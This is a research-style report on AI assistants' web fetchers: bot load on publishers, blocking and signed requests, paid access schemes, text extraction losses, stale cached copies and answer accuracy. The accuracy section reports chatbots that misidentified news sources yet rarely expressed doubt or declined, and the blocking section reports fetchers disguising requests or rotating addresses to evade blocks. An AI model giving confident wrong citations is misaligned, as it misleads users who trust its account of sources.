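The most widely quoted figures on server load come from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that the foundation's bandwidth use has risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, because they visit obscure pages as well as the popular ones that most human readers want. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in five caching centres around the world, but obscure pages more often have to come from one of its two main data centres.

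These figures cover all bots, although Chen and colleagues quote them as figures for AI bots. They are a poor guide to what fetchers cost. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) attributes most of the growth to programs that collect material to train AI models, especially the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons.

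Fetchers probably strain a site differently from training crawlers. They fetch pages to answer people's questions, so they should request popular pages, and be served from caches, more often than crawlers do. Breaking news is the exception. After the announcement of Pope Leo XIV on 8 May 2025, large numbers of readers opened an article that editors were constantly updating, and each update forced the caches to discard their copies. Fetchers answering questions about the new pope would have requested the article at the same time.

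The load per question also varies a great deal. Chen and colleagues counted one request per question from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they had supplied the address. An open question probably causes something closer to the 10 to 40 fetches that Sayyid-Ali and colleagues report. A question answered from a stored copy adds no load to the publisher's site.

### Blocks and signed requests

A site can enforce a refusal on its own server or through a network provider. The simplest method is to reject requests by the name a program declares. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable news sites did this to both ClaudeBot and an older Anthropic name. This method works on programs that give their real name and stop when blocked. In Cloudflare's 2025 test, ChatGPT made no further attempts after receiving a block page.

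OpenAI and Google also publish the network addresses their fetchers use, so a site can check whether a visitor using a fetcher's name comes from a listed address, or block those addresses. Anthropic advises against blocking its addresses, because a blocked bot can't read the site's robots.txt.

None of this works well against xAI's fetcher, whose 8,286 requests in the study came from 7,774 different addresses. When Chen and colleagues checked 100 of the requests by hand, 62 came from internet or phone companies and 38 from hosting providers. A site that blocked all those networks would shut out human readers too. The remaining option is to give visitors a test that a real browser can pass. Cloudflare says the disguised Perplexity requests failed its tests.

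Cloudflare now makes some of these decisions by default. For sites joining its network from 15 September 2026, its announced policy is to block training crawlers and agents on pages that carry advertising, unless the owner chooses otherwise. Search crawlers are still allowed. Chowdhury puts Cloudflare's share of the web at more than 20%, so the setting could affect many new sites. The block works only if Cloudflare recognises the visitor.

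Web Bot Auth is meant to let sites identify fetchers reliably. The operator of a fetcher publishes a public key at a standard address on its website. The fetcher signs parts of each request with the matching private key and names the operator's site in a header. The publisher's server retrieves the public key and checks the signature. An impostor can no longer pass as ChatGPT just by copying its user-agent string, because the impostor doesn't have the private key.

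An IETF working group adopted the proposal on 1 September 2026, a step towards making it a standard. ChatGPT's agent was already signing its requests in August 2025, according to Corral and colleagues, and TollBit (2026) reports that Google is experimenting with signatures for Google-Agent. A signature identifies the operator but doesn't show what the operator will do with the page. Sites cannot make anyone sign. They can only treat unsigned visitors worse, and for now those include nearly every person using a browser.

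### Charging for access

Publishers want payment largely because AI companies send them few readers. Chowdhury reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI's programs requested several hundred pages for every visitor OpenAI sent to a site, compared with about 190 for Perplexity and five for Google. These ratios overstate the problem for fetchers because they include training crawls, which never produce a visit, and miss some visits from mobile apps.

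Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl lets a site set a price for each crawler. A crawler that hasn't paid receives the code 402, "Payment Required", and Cloudflare handles the payments. The scheme entered private beta in July 2025. A year later it was still in beta, and Cloudflare had begun to rework it into Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content appears in an answer. Cloudflare said it did this because fetch counts are a poor measure of value and one fetch can serve many users. It calls the new version an experiment, and the partners it has named, Ceramic.ai and You.com, are much smaller than the companies whose fetchers appear most often in publishers' logs.

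Other schemes build on robots.txt. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site link from that file to a machine-readable licence, which can include a price. Cloudflare's Content-Signal lines state whether a site permits search, use in AI answers and AI training. Mehri and colleagues found such lines on 26 of their 569 start-up sites. Like the rest of robots.txt, these lines work only if whoever runs the bot chooses to follow them. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic began to recognise a general signal against AI training, based on a draft from an IETF group. The signal covers only training, so it does not affect Claude-User's fetches.

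Chowdhury's terms.txt would let a site charge without going through Cloudflare. The site publishes a file that lists whether access is free, paid or refused for each part of the site and each purpose. The fetcher sends a signed request that declares its purpose. The server returns the page with a signed receipt if the terms permit the visit, or a 402 with the price if they require payment. A fetcher can also send a token that shows its user subscribes to the site without identifying the user, so an assistant could read an article its user has already paid for. The prototype adds 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to each request. The scheme cannot stop an unsigned fetcher from reading public pages or prove that a declared purpose is true. So far it is one researcher's proposal with working code.

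The prices under discussion are small. In Chowdhury's example, an agent pays one cent for a premium article. A developer pays about two cents for Claude Fable 5.2 to read an average web page once, so buying the article would cost about half as much as having the model read it. AI companies could presumably afford that, but they have little reason to agree to pay while most pages remain free to any fetcher.

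## What is lost when a page is turned into text

When a site accepts a fetcher's request, its server sends a file written for a browser. Much of an HTML file is layout, programs and menus, so software has to pick out the text before the model reads anything, a step called extraction. AI companies publish little about how they do this, and most of what outsiders know comes from giving the services test pages and asking what is on them.

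### One small page, step by step

A much shortened version of the museum's visitor page might look like this:

```html
<head>
  <style>table { color: green }</style>
  <script type="application/ld+json">
    {"@type": "Museum", "telephone": "020 7946 0142"}
  </script>
</head>
<body>
  <nav>Home | Exhibitions | Shop</nav>
  <main>
    <h1>Plan your visit</h1>
    <p>Open Tuesday to Sunday, 10:00 to 17:00.</p>
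    <table>
      <tr><th>Adult</th><th>Child</th></tr>
      <tr><td>£12</td><td>£6</td></tr>
    </table>
    <p id="notice"></p>
    <script>
      document.getElementById("notice").textContent =
        "Closed 14 to 20 December for repairs";
    </script>
  </main>
  <footer>Sign up for our newsletter</footer>
</body>
```

The extractor first turns the file's bytes into characters, using the file type and character encoding in the server's Content-Type header. With the wrong encoding, "£12" can become "Â£12". The extractor then deletes everything inside the style and script tags. That removes the table's colour, but also the telephone number and the closure notice. The number is in a block of JSON-LD, structured data that sites publish mainly for search engines. The notice appears only when a browser runs the script.

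Next, the extractor separates the main text from menus, advertisements and other clutter. The museum has put its main text in a `main` tag, so the menu and the newsletter line are easy to drop. On less tidy pages, the software has to guess from clues such as how much text each block contains. Finally, it converts what remains to plain text or Markdown, and cuts the result if it exceeds a limit. In Markdown, the page becomes:

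```
# Plan your visit

Open Tuesday to Sunday, 10:00 to 17:00.

| Adult | Child |
|---|---|
| £12 | £6 |
```

The model can now answer that a child pays £6, but it can't give the telephone number. It may also send someone to a closed building on 15 December, because the text doesn't show that a notice is missing.

### File types that OpenAI rejects

Some tools reject certain file formats. Chen and colleagues produced the same text in eight formats, with five of their secret codes in each file. Anthropic's and xAI's tools returned the codes from all eight, including Word documents (DOCX), which Anthropic's documentation does not list as supported. OpenAI's tool returned them from HTML, plain text, JSON and PDF, but it downloaded the Markdown, XML, CSV and DOCX files and then reported an unsupported content type.

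To find the cause, the researchers served the same 2 KB of content under five Content-Type headers. OpenAI read it as `text/html` and `text/plain` but rejected it as `text/markdown`, `application/xml` and `text/csv`. A publisher could therefore presumably make a Markdown file readable to OpenAI by labelling it plain text.

The researchers then asked the services to quote the first three lines of 299 public files from popular sites. OpenAI refused 98% of the XML files and read 95% of the plain-text ones. Google refused every file labelled `application/xml` but returned content from most of those labelled `text/xml`. Anthropic refused 14% to 19% of the files of each type and gave the site's domain as the reason.

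The XML files were sitemaps and news feeds, which few people will miss. The lack of CSV is more serious, because many public bodies publish statistics in that format.

### Text that only a browser shows

Chen and colleagues also built five versions of a page to test whether the services read text that depends on JavaScript. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all returned the five codes in the first version, which was ordinary HTML. In the other versions, four of the codes were inside script tags, and no service returned any of those four.

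Two of these versions scrambled the codes, so a fetcher could read them only by running the script. No fetcher ran it, or even requested it when it was in a separate file. The other two versions had readable codes in the page's source, one in a data block that a script copied onto the page and the other in JSON-LD. The researchers infer that the services remove script tags and their contents before the model receives the page. About 40% of the popular homepages they checked contain JSON-LD, but they did not measure how much of it also appears as visible text, so the loss could be small.

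Some sites lose nearly all their content when their pages are turned into text. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a programming tutorial that loads its instructions with JavaScript. Claude received only the title, a preview notice and the placeholder for a menu. Agents that operate a full browser, such as Meta's Muse, should be able to read such pages.

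### Finding the main text

Separating an article from its surroundings is an old problem, and on articles the software now does it well. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, collected 2,008 pages of seven types between September 2025 and March 2026, and tested 13 extractors on 1,497 of them. He scored each extractor with F1, which combines precision (the share of the extracted words that belong to the main text) and recall (the share of the main text's words that the extractor kept). If P is precision and R is recall, F1 is 2PR / (P + R). The table gives the range for six leading extractors:

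| Page type | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Documentation | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Service (a company's marketing page) | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Forum | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Listing (summaries of many items) | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Collection (a grid of products) | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.67 |

An extractor that kept half of the main text and nothing else would score 0.67, the same as the best result on product pages. Extractors do badly on forums because many of them delete any block that the page's code labels as a comment. This removes clutter below news articles but also deletes the discussion on forums.

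Extractors that remove more clutter also tend to lose more of the main text. Goose3 let in only 2.4% of the test phrases from menus and other clutter, but lost half of the phrases it should have kept. Resiliparse kept about three quarters of the required phrases and let in 22.8% of the unwanted ones. Keeping more text is probably better for an assistant, since a model can ignore a menu but can't recover a missing paragraph.

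Foley wrote the extractor that scored highest overall and tuned it on these same pages. It also came first among the seven extractors he tested on the 511 pages he had held back, scoring 0.90 against the runner-up's 0.84, so the tuning doesn't explain its lead. However, an AI model drafted the reference texts, and only one person checked them.

What an extractor drops also depends on how "main text" is defined. *Dripper* (2025) describes another large benchmark, which counts user comments as main text but excludes usernames and timestamps. An extractor with a perfect score would give the model a forum thread without who wrote each post or when. If a user asks whether some advice is still current, the missing date may matter more than the text that was kept.

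Extractors differ even more on tables and code. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran three common extractors on web pages for training data, then applied the same quality filter to each set of results. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filter did so with more than one extractor. This shows that the choice of extractor can change the text a great deal, but it is weak evidence of how many fetched pages go missing, because assistants don't necessarily apply such a filter.

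Anyone can download all of these extractors, but the AI companies don't say which software they use. Anthropic's fetch tool may do little to remove menus. In the small test by Agent Ecosystem Testing, Claude reported that the tool had removed the styling, but that navigation made up the first 60% to 65% of a short page. These percentages are rough, since Claude also estimated the page's length at about 14,000 characters, when the tester's script had counted 25,925.

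### Long pages

A navigation menu left in the text does the most harm when the tool also cuts the page off at a length limit. Agent Ecosystem Testing set the limit on Anthropic's fetch tool to 5,000 tokens and fetched a long tutorial. The menu used all 5,000, and the text stopped in the middle of a link before the tutorial began. A developer who sets a low limit to save money may therefore pay for a result that contains only the menu.

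Chen and colleagues placed codes at different depths in pages of up to 2 MB to test how much of a page each service reads. xAI returned every code on pages of up to 512 KB. On 1 MB and 2 MB pages, it returned only the codes in the first half megabyte and gave no warning that the rest was missing. The servers sent the whole page each time, and xAI's fetcher usually requests a page five to seven times per question. A publisher therefore usually sends 10 to 14 MB per question for a 2 MB page, though the model uses only half a megabyte.

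OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools found every code at every page size, but they used very different amounts of input. The researchers had left Anthropic's optional size limit off, and its input grew with the page, reaching about 760,000 tokens at 2 MB. That is about 50% more than the usual estimate of four bytes per token would give, and it would cost about $6 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. OpenAI's input rose on small pages and then levelled off. Its tool can search within a page, which may be how it finds the last code without reading everything before it.

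Few pages are this long. The median homepage in the study was 158 KB, well within xAI's limit. On a 4 KB page, OpenAI used more than twice as many tokens as the other two, mostly for search and tool text rather than the page.

### Letting the model write the filter

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced dynamic filtering, which lets Claude write a program to filter a page before reading it. For example, the program might print only the lines around the word "Sunday". If the answer isn't there, Claude can write another program.

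In Chen and colleagues' tests on 8 KB pages, the version with filtering, which is meant to save tokens, used 8 to 22 times as many input tokens as the basic version, and its answers were no better. One call on a 128 KB page used about 2 million tokens and cost about $4. Much of the increase is probably because each program Claude runs adds a turn in which the model processes the conversation again. The researchers could see that Claude had run code, but not what had used all the tokens.

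Filtering could save very little in this test. An 8 KB page is about 2,000 tokens, so even a perfect filter could save no more than that, and the programs and their output add tokens. The test pages were also plain prose with codes throughout, so they had no long irrelevant parts to discard. The 128 KB page left more room for savings, but filtering it still used far more tokens than not filtering, and it contained the same kind of text.

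Filtering did much better in Anthropic's own tests, which required searching many websites. *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports that, across two models and two benchmarks, scores rose by an average of 11 percentage points and input tokens fell by 24%. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are deliberately hard to find, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 45.3% to 61.6%. But when Anthropic weighted the tokens by price, filtering raised the cost of using Opus 4.6 and lowered the cost of using the cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

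Filtering therefore looks worthwhile when research covers many long pages, but wasteful for a single question about a short page. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具* lists two newer versions of the tool, which may use fewer tokens than the one in the study. The basic version is still available.

### Markdown for agents and llms.txt

Publishers can avoid some of these losses by supplying clean text themselves. One way to do this is through content negotiation, a feature of the web since the 1990s. The client lists its preferred formats in the Accept header, and the server chooses one. Cloudflare can convert a customer's HTML pages to Markdown for any client that requests it. In a sample response from Cloudflare (2026), a header gives the length of a 2,899-byte page as 725 tokens, so the client can check the token count before passing the text to a model.

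Some of the advertised savings are misleading. Checkly's *The Current State of Content Negotiation for AI Agents (Feb 2026)* (2026) reports that one of the company's documentation pages took 180,573 tokens as raw HTML and 478 as Markdown, but an extractor would have removed most of that HTML anyway. Agent Ecosystem Testing compared what reached Claude and found the Markdown version about 60% to 65% shorter, again by Claude's own estimate.

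Coding agents often request Markdown, and chat assistants rarely do. Checkly found in February 2026 that Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode requested it, while four other coding agents did not. *Which AI actually reads your site?* (2026), by the software consultancy Evil Martians, reports on the company's own website logs from September and October. Claude Code took Markdown on 88% of its requests and ChatGPT-User on 0.7%. GitHub Copilot, one of the four agents that had not requested Markdown in February, took it every time.

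Chen and colleagues saw no identifiable fetcher request Markdown specifically, which seems to contradict the figure for Claude Code. However, they tested Anthropic's API tool, and Roots' *Some SEO Plugins Claim Markdown for AI but Ignore the Accept Header* includes a log entry in which Claude Code uses the same name as that tool, Claude-User. In any case, only 12 of the 776 popular homepages in the study returned Markdown on request.

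OpenAI's tool could not read a site that sent every visitor Markdown labelled as Markdown. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's John Mueller has called serving Markdown to AI bots "a stupid idea" and questioned whether the bots can follow the links in it.

The other format, llms.txt, is a guide to a site rather than a copy of its pages. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed it in September 2024. The site publishes a Markdown file with a title, a summary and an annotated list of its most useful pages, so that a model can go straight to the right one. The name resembles robots.txt, but the file doesn't set rules for what crawlers may access.

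Many sites have the file, but assistants hardly ever read it. In *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, Linehan (2026) found it on 28% of the domains that use the analytics service of Ahrefs, a search-marketing company. In May 2026, 97% of those files received no requests. Assistants such as ChatGPT-User made 2.5% of the requests for the rest. Evil Martians counted 593 requests for the file and its longer version in two months. Named assistants and coding agents made 47 of those requests, including 43 by Claude Code. The fetchers can read the file when someone gives them its address, but they don't look for it on their own.

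They may not be missing much. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files and found that about two thirds came from templates, mostly those of website builders and plugins. More than a fifth contained no links. By contrast, files from one popular plugin, All in One SEO, had a median of 138 links and 8,772 tokens. A model that started with a file of that length would read more text than three average web pages contain before opening any of the linked pages.

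## Stored copies and how old the answer's source may be

After extracting a page's text, a service can discard it or keep it for the next person who asks. Keeping it saves the time needed to fetch the page again. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, requested 149 live pages and waited a median of 0.9 seconds, but one request in twenty took more than 2.8 seconds. Anthropic says its fetch tool stores results for speed and to avoid redundant requests. But the page may have changed since the service stored it.

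### What the caching rules ask

Browsers and networks such as Cloudflare's have long kept copies of pages, and the web has a standard for doing so. As Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke set out in *RFC 9111*, a site can send a Cache-Control header with a page to tell any cache (a store of copies) what it may do:

| Setting | What it asks of a cache |
|---|---|
| `max-age=600` | reuse the copy for up to 600 seconds, then treat it as out of date |
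| `no-cache` | check with the site before every reuse |
| `private` | keep the page only in a cache that serves one user, such as a browser's |
| `no-store` | do not keep the page at all |

A cache can check a page without downloading it again. The server labels each version with a last-modified date or a code called an ETag, and the cache sends that label back in a conditional request. If the page is unchanged, the server replies "304 Not Modified" and leaves out the content. Otherwise it sends the new version. In their simulations, Mansoor and colleagues allowed 150 milliseconds for a conditional request and 800 for a full fetch.

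It is debatable whether these rules bind an AI service. Caches must obey Cache-Control, but the standard's requirements don't necessarily cover what an application does with a page after retrieving it. An AI company could argue that it is storing extracted text for its own application, not running a web cache. Fielding and colleagues urge applications with hidden stores to define how they treat the header, and say that reusing a `no-store` page for unrelated requests would probably be "surprising and confusing to users and authors". Using a page retrieved for one user to answer another user's question closely fits that description.

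### Stored copies and search indexes

An answer may draw on old text if the service reuses a page it fetched for an earlier question, or if it reads a search index built in advance, as Google's tool does when it can.

OpenAI also offers its cached mode, which uses only saved pages, to some organisations in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* says this reduces the chance of staff queries going to an outside search provider. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any page by a set time, and the results may not show when it saved the page. It advises against using this mode to prove what a page said at a given moment.

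OpenAI's tool has live access by default, which lets it contact a site but doesn't guarantee that it will. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the tool often answered from a stored copy without sending the site a request.

### How one user's page answers another's question

If a service answers a repeated question without visiting the site, it may have kept either the page or just its earlier answer. Chen and colleagues told these cases apart using the secret codes on their test pages. They asked for one code, which made the service fetch the page, and later asked for a different code on the same page. The earlier answer didn't contain the second code, so a correct reply with no new request in the server log meant the service had kept the page.

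OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused stored pages across accounts in every completed API trial. They also used these copies for requests sent from another country. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat shared pages between two logins every time, and Grok did so in two of three runs. Gemini reused a page only for the same login. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for every question.

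Sharing stored copies could expose private information if one person's personalised page were shown to someone else. The researchers tested this with links that contained a user's identifier, like those in marketing emails, and found no leak. OpenAI and xAI treated each link as a separate page. Anthropic did the same for some identifiers and removed others before fetching, so everyone received the same generic page. The test did not cover the consumer apps or pages personalised through cookies.

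### How long the copies last

Chen and colleagues tested whether Cache-Control affects reuse by serving pages with 19 different settings and asking about each page again after 2.5 to 80 minutes. OpenAI reused every page for about 30 minutes and then fetched it again, regardless of the header. This was sooner than required for a page that allowed an hour's reuse. xAI never refetched a page during the test, even if it was marked `no-store`. None of the three services' API fetchers sent a conditional request.

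Anthropic changed how it handled `no-store` pages during the study. On 7 and 15 October 2026 it reused them like any other pages, but from 17 October it fetched them again for every question. It continued to reuse pages marked `private` or `no-cache`. The change shows that an AI company can adopt an existing rule without waiting for a new standard, and that measurements like these can go out of date within weeks.

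In a separate test, the researchers changed a page after a service had read it. Corrections began to appear in OpenAI's answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI gave outdated answers for a day or more. Anthropic kept every HTML test page for over three days. Repeated questions didn't make OpenAI or xAI keep a page longer, so a popular page should not be more out of date than an obscure one.

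After OpenAI's fetcher had downloaded the corrected page, about 60% of the answers still gave the old version. These answers used about a third fewer input tokens than the updated ones and arrived sooner, as though the model had not read a new page. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's tool answers from a stored copy and uses the fetch to update that copy for the next question, but they call this a guess because they could not see inside the tool.

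All of these pages were on two newly registered domains, and services may treat an established news site differently, so the researchers also asked about 90 popular homepages that change often. Anthropic's tool reports when it retrieved each page, and 65% of its answers came from copies more than an hour old, including 7% from copies more than a week old. Where a site had set a limit on how long a copy could be reused, 76% of the answers came from a copy older than the limit. The test was inconclusive for OpenAI, xAI and Google because they reported no retrieval time, and without one an outsider cannot reliably tell an old quotation from a wrong one.

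No single time limit suits every page, since half an hour is too long for a live football score and needlessly short for an old court ruling. Mansoor and colleagues designed a cache that accounts for how quickly different kinds of page change. In simulation, one version avoided 97.3% of searches without giving any outdated answers. But on two outside sets of questions, a version that learned its estimates from data could reuse far fewer copies, because it had learned how often kinds of site change, not when real events happen.

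### Reading counters that only go up

Chen and colleagues measured delays more exactly using eight public web addresses that each return a steadily rising number, such as the latest item number on the forum Hacker News. An old number can be dated to roughly when it was last correct. They asked each service for the current values every 45 minutes for about three days and recorded the true values every five minutes.

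On most of the counters, Google's typical answer was almost current, OpenAI's was about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. The Cache-Control header made no visible difference. OpenAI's delay is consistent with answering each question from the previous fetch. The questions were 45 minutes apart, so those answers would be at least 45 minutes old.

Google's result probably doesn't carry over to ordinary news pages. Its index is likely to lack pages like raw counters, so the tool probably fetched them live. When a fetch failed, Google typically gave a value more than a day old, whereas after a successful fetch the value was current to within minutes.

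Anthropic treated `no-store` inconsistently. One of the counters was a random-number service run by NIST, the US standards institute, which marks its pages `no-store`. In most rounds, Anthropic answered from a copy dated 24 October, by then more than ten days old. Anthropic had started fetching the researchers' own `no-store` pages afresh a week before that date, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

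### Remembered failures

Services can store errors as well as pages. The caching standard allows this for errors such as "404 Not Found", and it saves repeated requests for pages that don't exist. It does more harm when the error was temporary, because the service may keep returning the error after the page is available again.

Chen and colleagues set up new pages that returned an error, asked AI assistants about them, then repaired the pages and asked again. Anthropic sent no new request for a repaired page during the test, which ran for up to about 11 hours, and its answers still described the page as broken. OpenAI sent none for about 25 minutes, then fetched the working page, but in 70% of trials its answer still quoted the original error. xAI promptly detected when a page recovered from a 503 (unavailable) or 403 (forbidden), but never rechecked one that had returned a 404.

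This makes Anthropic's practice of giving up after one failed request more harmful. If a museum's server restarts just as someone asks Claude about opening hours, Claude may report the page as unavailable for the rest of the working day. If Anthropic shares remembered failures between users, as it does pages, one badly timed question would affect everyone who asks later.

### A correction published at 09:00

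Suppose a news site publishes a wrong casualty figure and corrects it at 09:00. The page is marked `max-age=600`. At 08:55 someone had asked each service about the article, so each had read the wrong figure. A cache that followed the header would stop relying on its copy at 09:05. If the services treat this site as they treated the test pages, later users may be told the following:

| | 09:20 | 10:00 | 18:00 |
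|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | the wrong figure, from the 08:55 copy | either figure: the tool fetches the corrected page but may answer from the old copy | probably the right figure, if the 10:00 question refreshed the copy |
| Anthropic | the wrong figure | the wrong figure | the wrong figure |
| xAI | the wrong figure | the wrong figure | probably the wrong figure |
| Google, article in its index | depends on when Google last indexed the article | the same | the same, but with more time for an update |
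| Google, article not in its index | the right figure | the right figure | the right figure |

If nobody had asked before 09:00, the first question would have led OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to fetch the corrected article. If nobody had asked OpenAI at 10:00, the question at 18:00 would have triggered the new fetch, and that user might still have got the wrong figure. Marking the article `no-store` would probably have fixed Anthropic's answers, judging by the test pages, but not OpenAI's at 09:20 or xAI's.

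Nothing in the answer shows users how old its source is. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) describes a developer who wanted to try a new feature of Slack, the workplace chat program. Claude read a stored copy of the documentation and treated it as current. Chat app users have no equivalent of the `use_cache` setting available to developers, but adding a meaningless item to the end of the address, such as `?x=4821`, may help. In API tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all treated the altered address as a new page and fetched it.

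### Why a publisher's log undercounts readers

When a service answers from a stored copy, the publisher's log doesn't record that answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask a service about one article, spread evenly over a day. If OpenAI keeps a single shared copy for half an hour, the publisher will see about 48 requests. It might see one from Anthropic. If the publisher charged one cent per fetch, those 1,000 answers would earn it about 48 cents from OpenAI, or perhaps one cent from Anthropic.

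The log can also overstate use, because xAI sends its requests in bursts and many of OpenAI's fetches in the correction tests led to answers that didn't use the new page. Only the AI companies know how often they reuse a page, since that depends on how many of their users ask about it. Publishers can use Cache-Control to limit how long a cache keeps a copy, but not how many answers use it.

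## How accurate answers built on fetched pages are

An assistant can have a complete copy of a page and still give a wrong answer. It may have picked the wrong page, such as the website of a museum with a similar name to the one the user asked about. It may have the right page but misstate what it says. Or the page may be false or out of date, as some stored copies are, so even a faithful answer is wrong. Many studies combine these failures in one error rate, although better search mainly helps with the first and a more careful model with the second.

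### What fetching adds

The clearest measurement of the benefit comes from questions about same-day news. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected articles from six regional BBC services on 14 days in February 2026. They used a model to turn the articles into 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions, and asked six chatbots these questions within about a day of the articles' publication.

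On the questions about the US and Canada, the chatbots answered 89% to 97% correctly with web search and 51% to 61% without it. Grok 4 improved the most, from about 52% to more than 96%. The scores without search were well above the 20% expected from guessing because models often have information about the people and places in a story and can rule out some of the options.

Real users don't supply five answer options, and when the researchers removed them for one day's questions, accuracy with search fell from 87% to about 71%. Models without search would presumably lose more. The BBC is also an easy case, since search engines index it well and other outlets cover many of the same stories. Search helped much less in Hindi, where GPT-5 gained 15 percentage points.

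Fetching can also raise a model's test score because many benchmarks are online with their answers, and the model may find them. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han et al., 2025) tested search agents on three popular benchmarks and found that, for about 3% of the questions, the agents came across copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. Blocking the site reduced accuracy on those questions by about 15%. The effect on an overall score is small, but it could matter when two leading models are a point apart. Questions written from the day's news largely avoid the problem.

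### Finding the right page

An early and widely quoted test measured how well AI search tools identify a news article from an excerpt. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave eight tools an excerpt from each article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. A Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results.

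The tools rarely indicated that they had failed. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt 15 times and never declined to answer. 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles than the free ones but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined to answer less often.

These figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary answers were wrong, even in 2025, because few people ask a chatbot where a paragraph came from. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, so the best possible response was sometimes "I can't find it". The test mainly showed that the tools guessed when they should have said they couldn't find the source.

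A year later, finding the right page was still the main difficulty. Suzgun and colleagues sorted the 1,497 errors in their test by cause. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had found no useful page, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the same topic with different details. It had misread a correct source in only 3.3%. One question, based on a BBC Hindi article, was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The article gave 7%, but the chatbots found English pages that gave 10% to 12% and used those figures. A user who followed the link would have found the chatbot's figure on the page and had no reason to doubt it.

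The breakdown is approximate. Three language models assigned the causes, and all three assigned the same cause to only 54.5% of the errors. An answer also counted as wrong if it differed from the BBC's figure, even if it came from a source that had correctly measured something slightly different. But the gap between the first two causes and misreading is too large for either problem to explain.

The chatbots scored 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in each of the other services' languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all queries from US servers, which may have made English results more likely, so users in India might get somewhat more accurate answers.

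Access rules appear to have reduced the chatbots' accuracy only a little in this test. The BBC restricts AI programs in its robots.txt. Claude never cited it, GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers, and Grok cited it in 28.5%. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, because other sites had the same facts. A chatbot would have no such alternative for a story that only one local newspaper had covered.

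### Scoring whether a page supports an answer

To test whether an answer misstates its sources, researchers usually split it into factual claims and check each one against the cited pages. The score is the share of claims the pages support.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) applies this method to the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Software gives each claim one of five labels. A claim is "clear" if a page states it directly and "vague" if a page supports it only loosely or by inference. Both count as support. A claim is "ambiguous" if the cited pages conflict, "incorrect" if a page contradicts it, and "omitted" if no cited page mentions it.

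Suppose an assistant has read the museum's visitor page and written an answer with five claims:

| Claim in the answer | What the page says | Label | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at 10:00 on Sundays | Tuesday to Sunday, 10:00 to 17:00 | clear | yes |
| It is closed on Mondays | Monday is not among the opening days | vague | yes |
| An adult ticket costs £12 | £12 | clear | yes |
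| A child's ticket costs £8 | £6 | incorrect | no |
| The museum has a café | nothing | omitted | no |

The answer scores 3/5, or 60%. A stricter scorer who accepted only direct statements would give it 2/5, or 40%, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

The score measures whether the page supports each claim, not whether the claim is true. The museum may well have a café. Deleting the last two claims would raise the score to 100%, but if the extractor had lost the closure notice, the answer would still send a visitor to a building that is closed for repairs. An answer that repeats false claims from a page would also score 100%.

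Xu and colleagues applied the method to 98,020 claims from Google's summaries for trending searches in March and April 2026. They found 11.0% of the claims unsupported: 7.0% omitted, 2.7% incorrect and 1.4% ambiguous. They checked each claim against all the pages cited in the summary, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it led to the wrong page.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11%. The researchers did not collect the text of videos and social media posts, which Google often cites. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some summaries also gave live figures such as temperatures, which had changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. The labelling seems reliable, since human reviewers agreed with the software on 98 of 100 sampled labels.

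The same data look much worse when counted by answer. A typical summary contained about a dozen claims, and only 41.9% of summaries had support for all of them, leaving 58% with at least one unsupported claim. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, another study of Google's summaries, commissioned by The New York Times in early 2026, found that the sources failed to back them in 37% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Those rates seem much worse than the per-claim result, but the two are compatible if that study counted whole answers.

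### Misstatements in news answers

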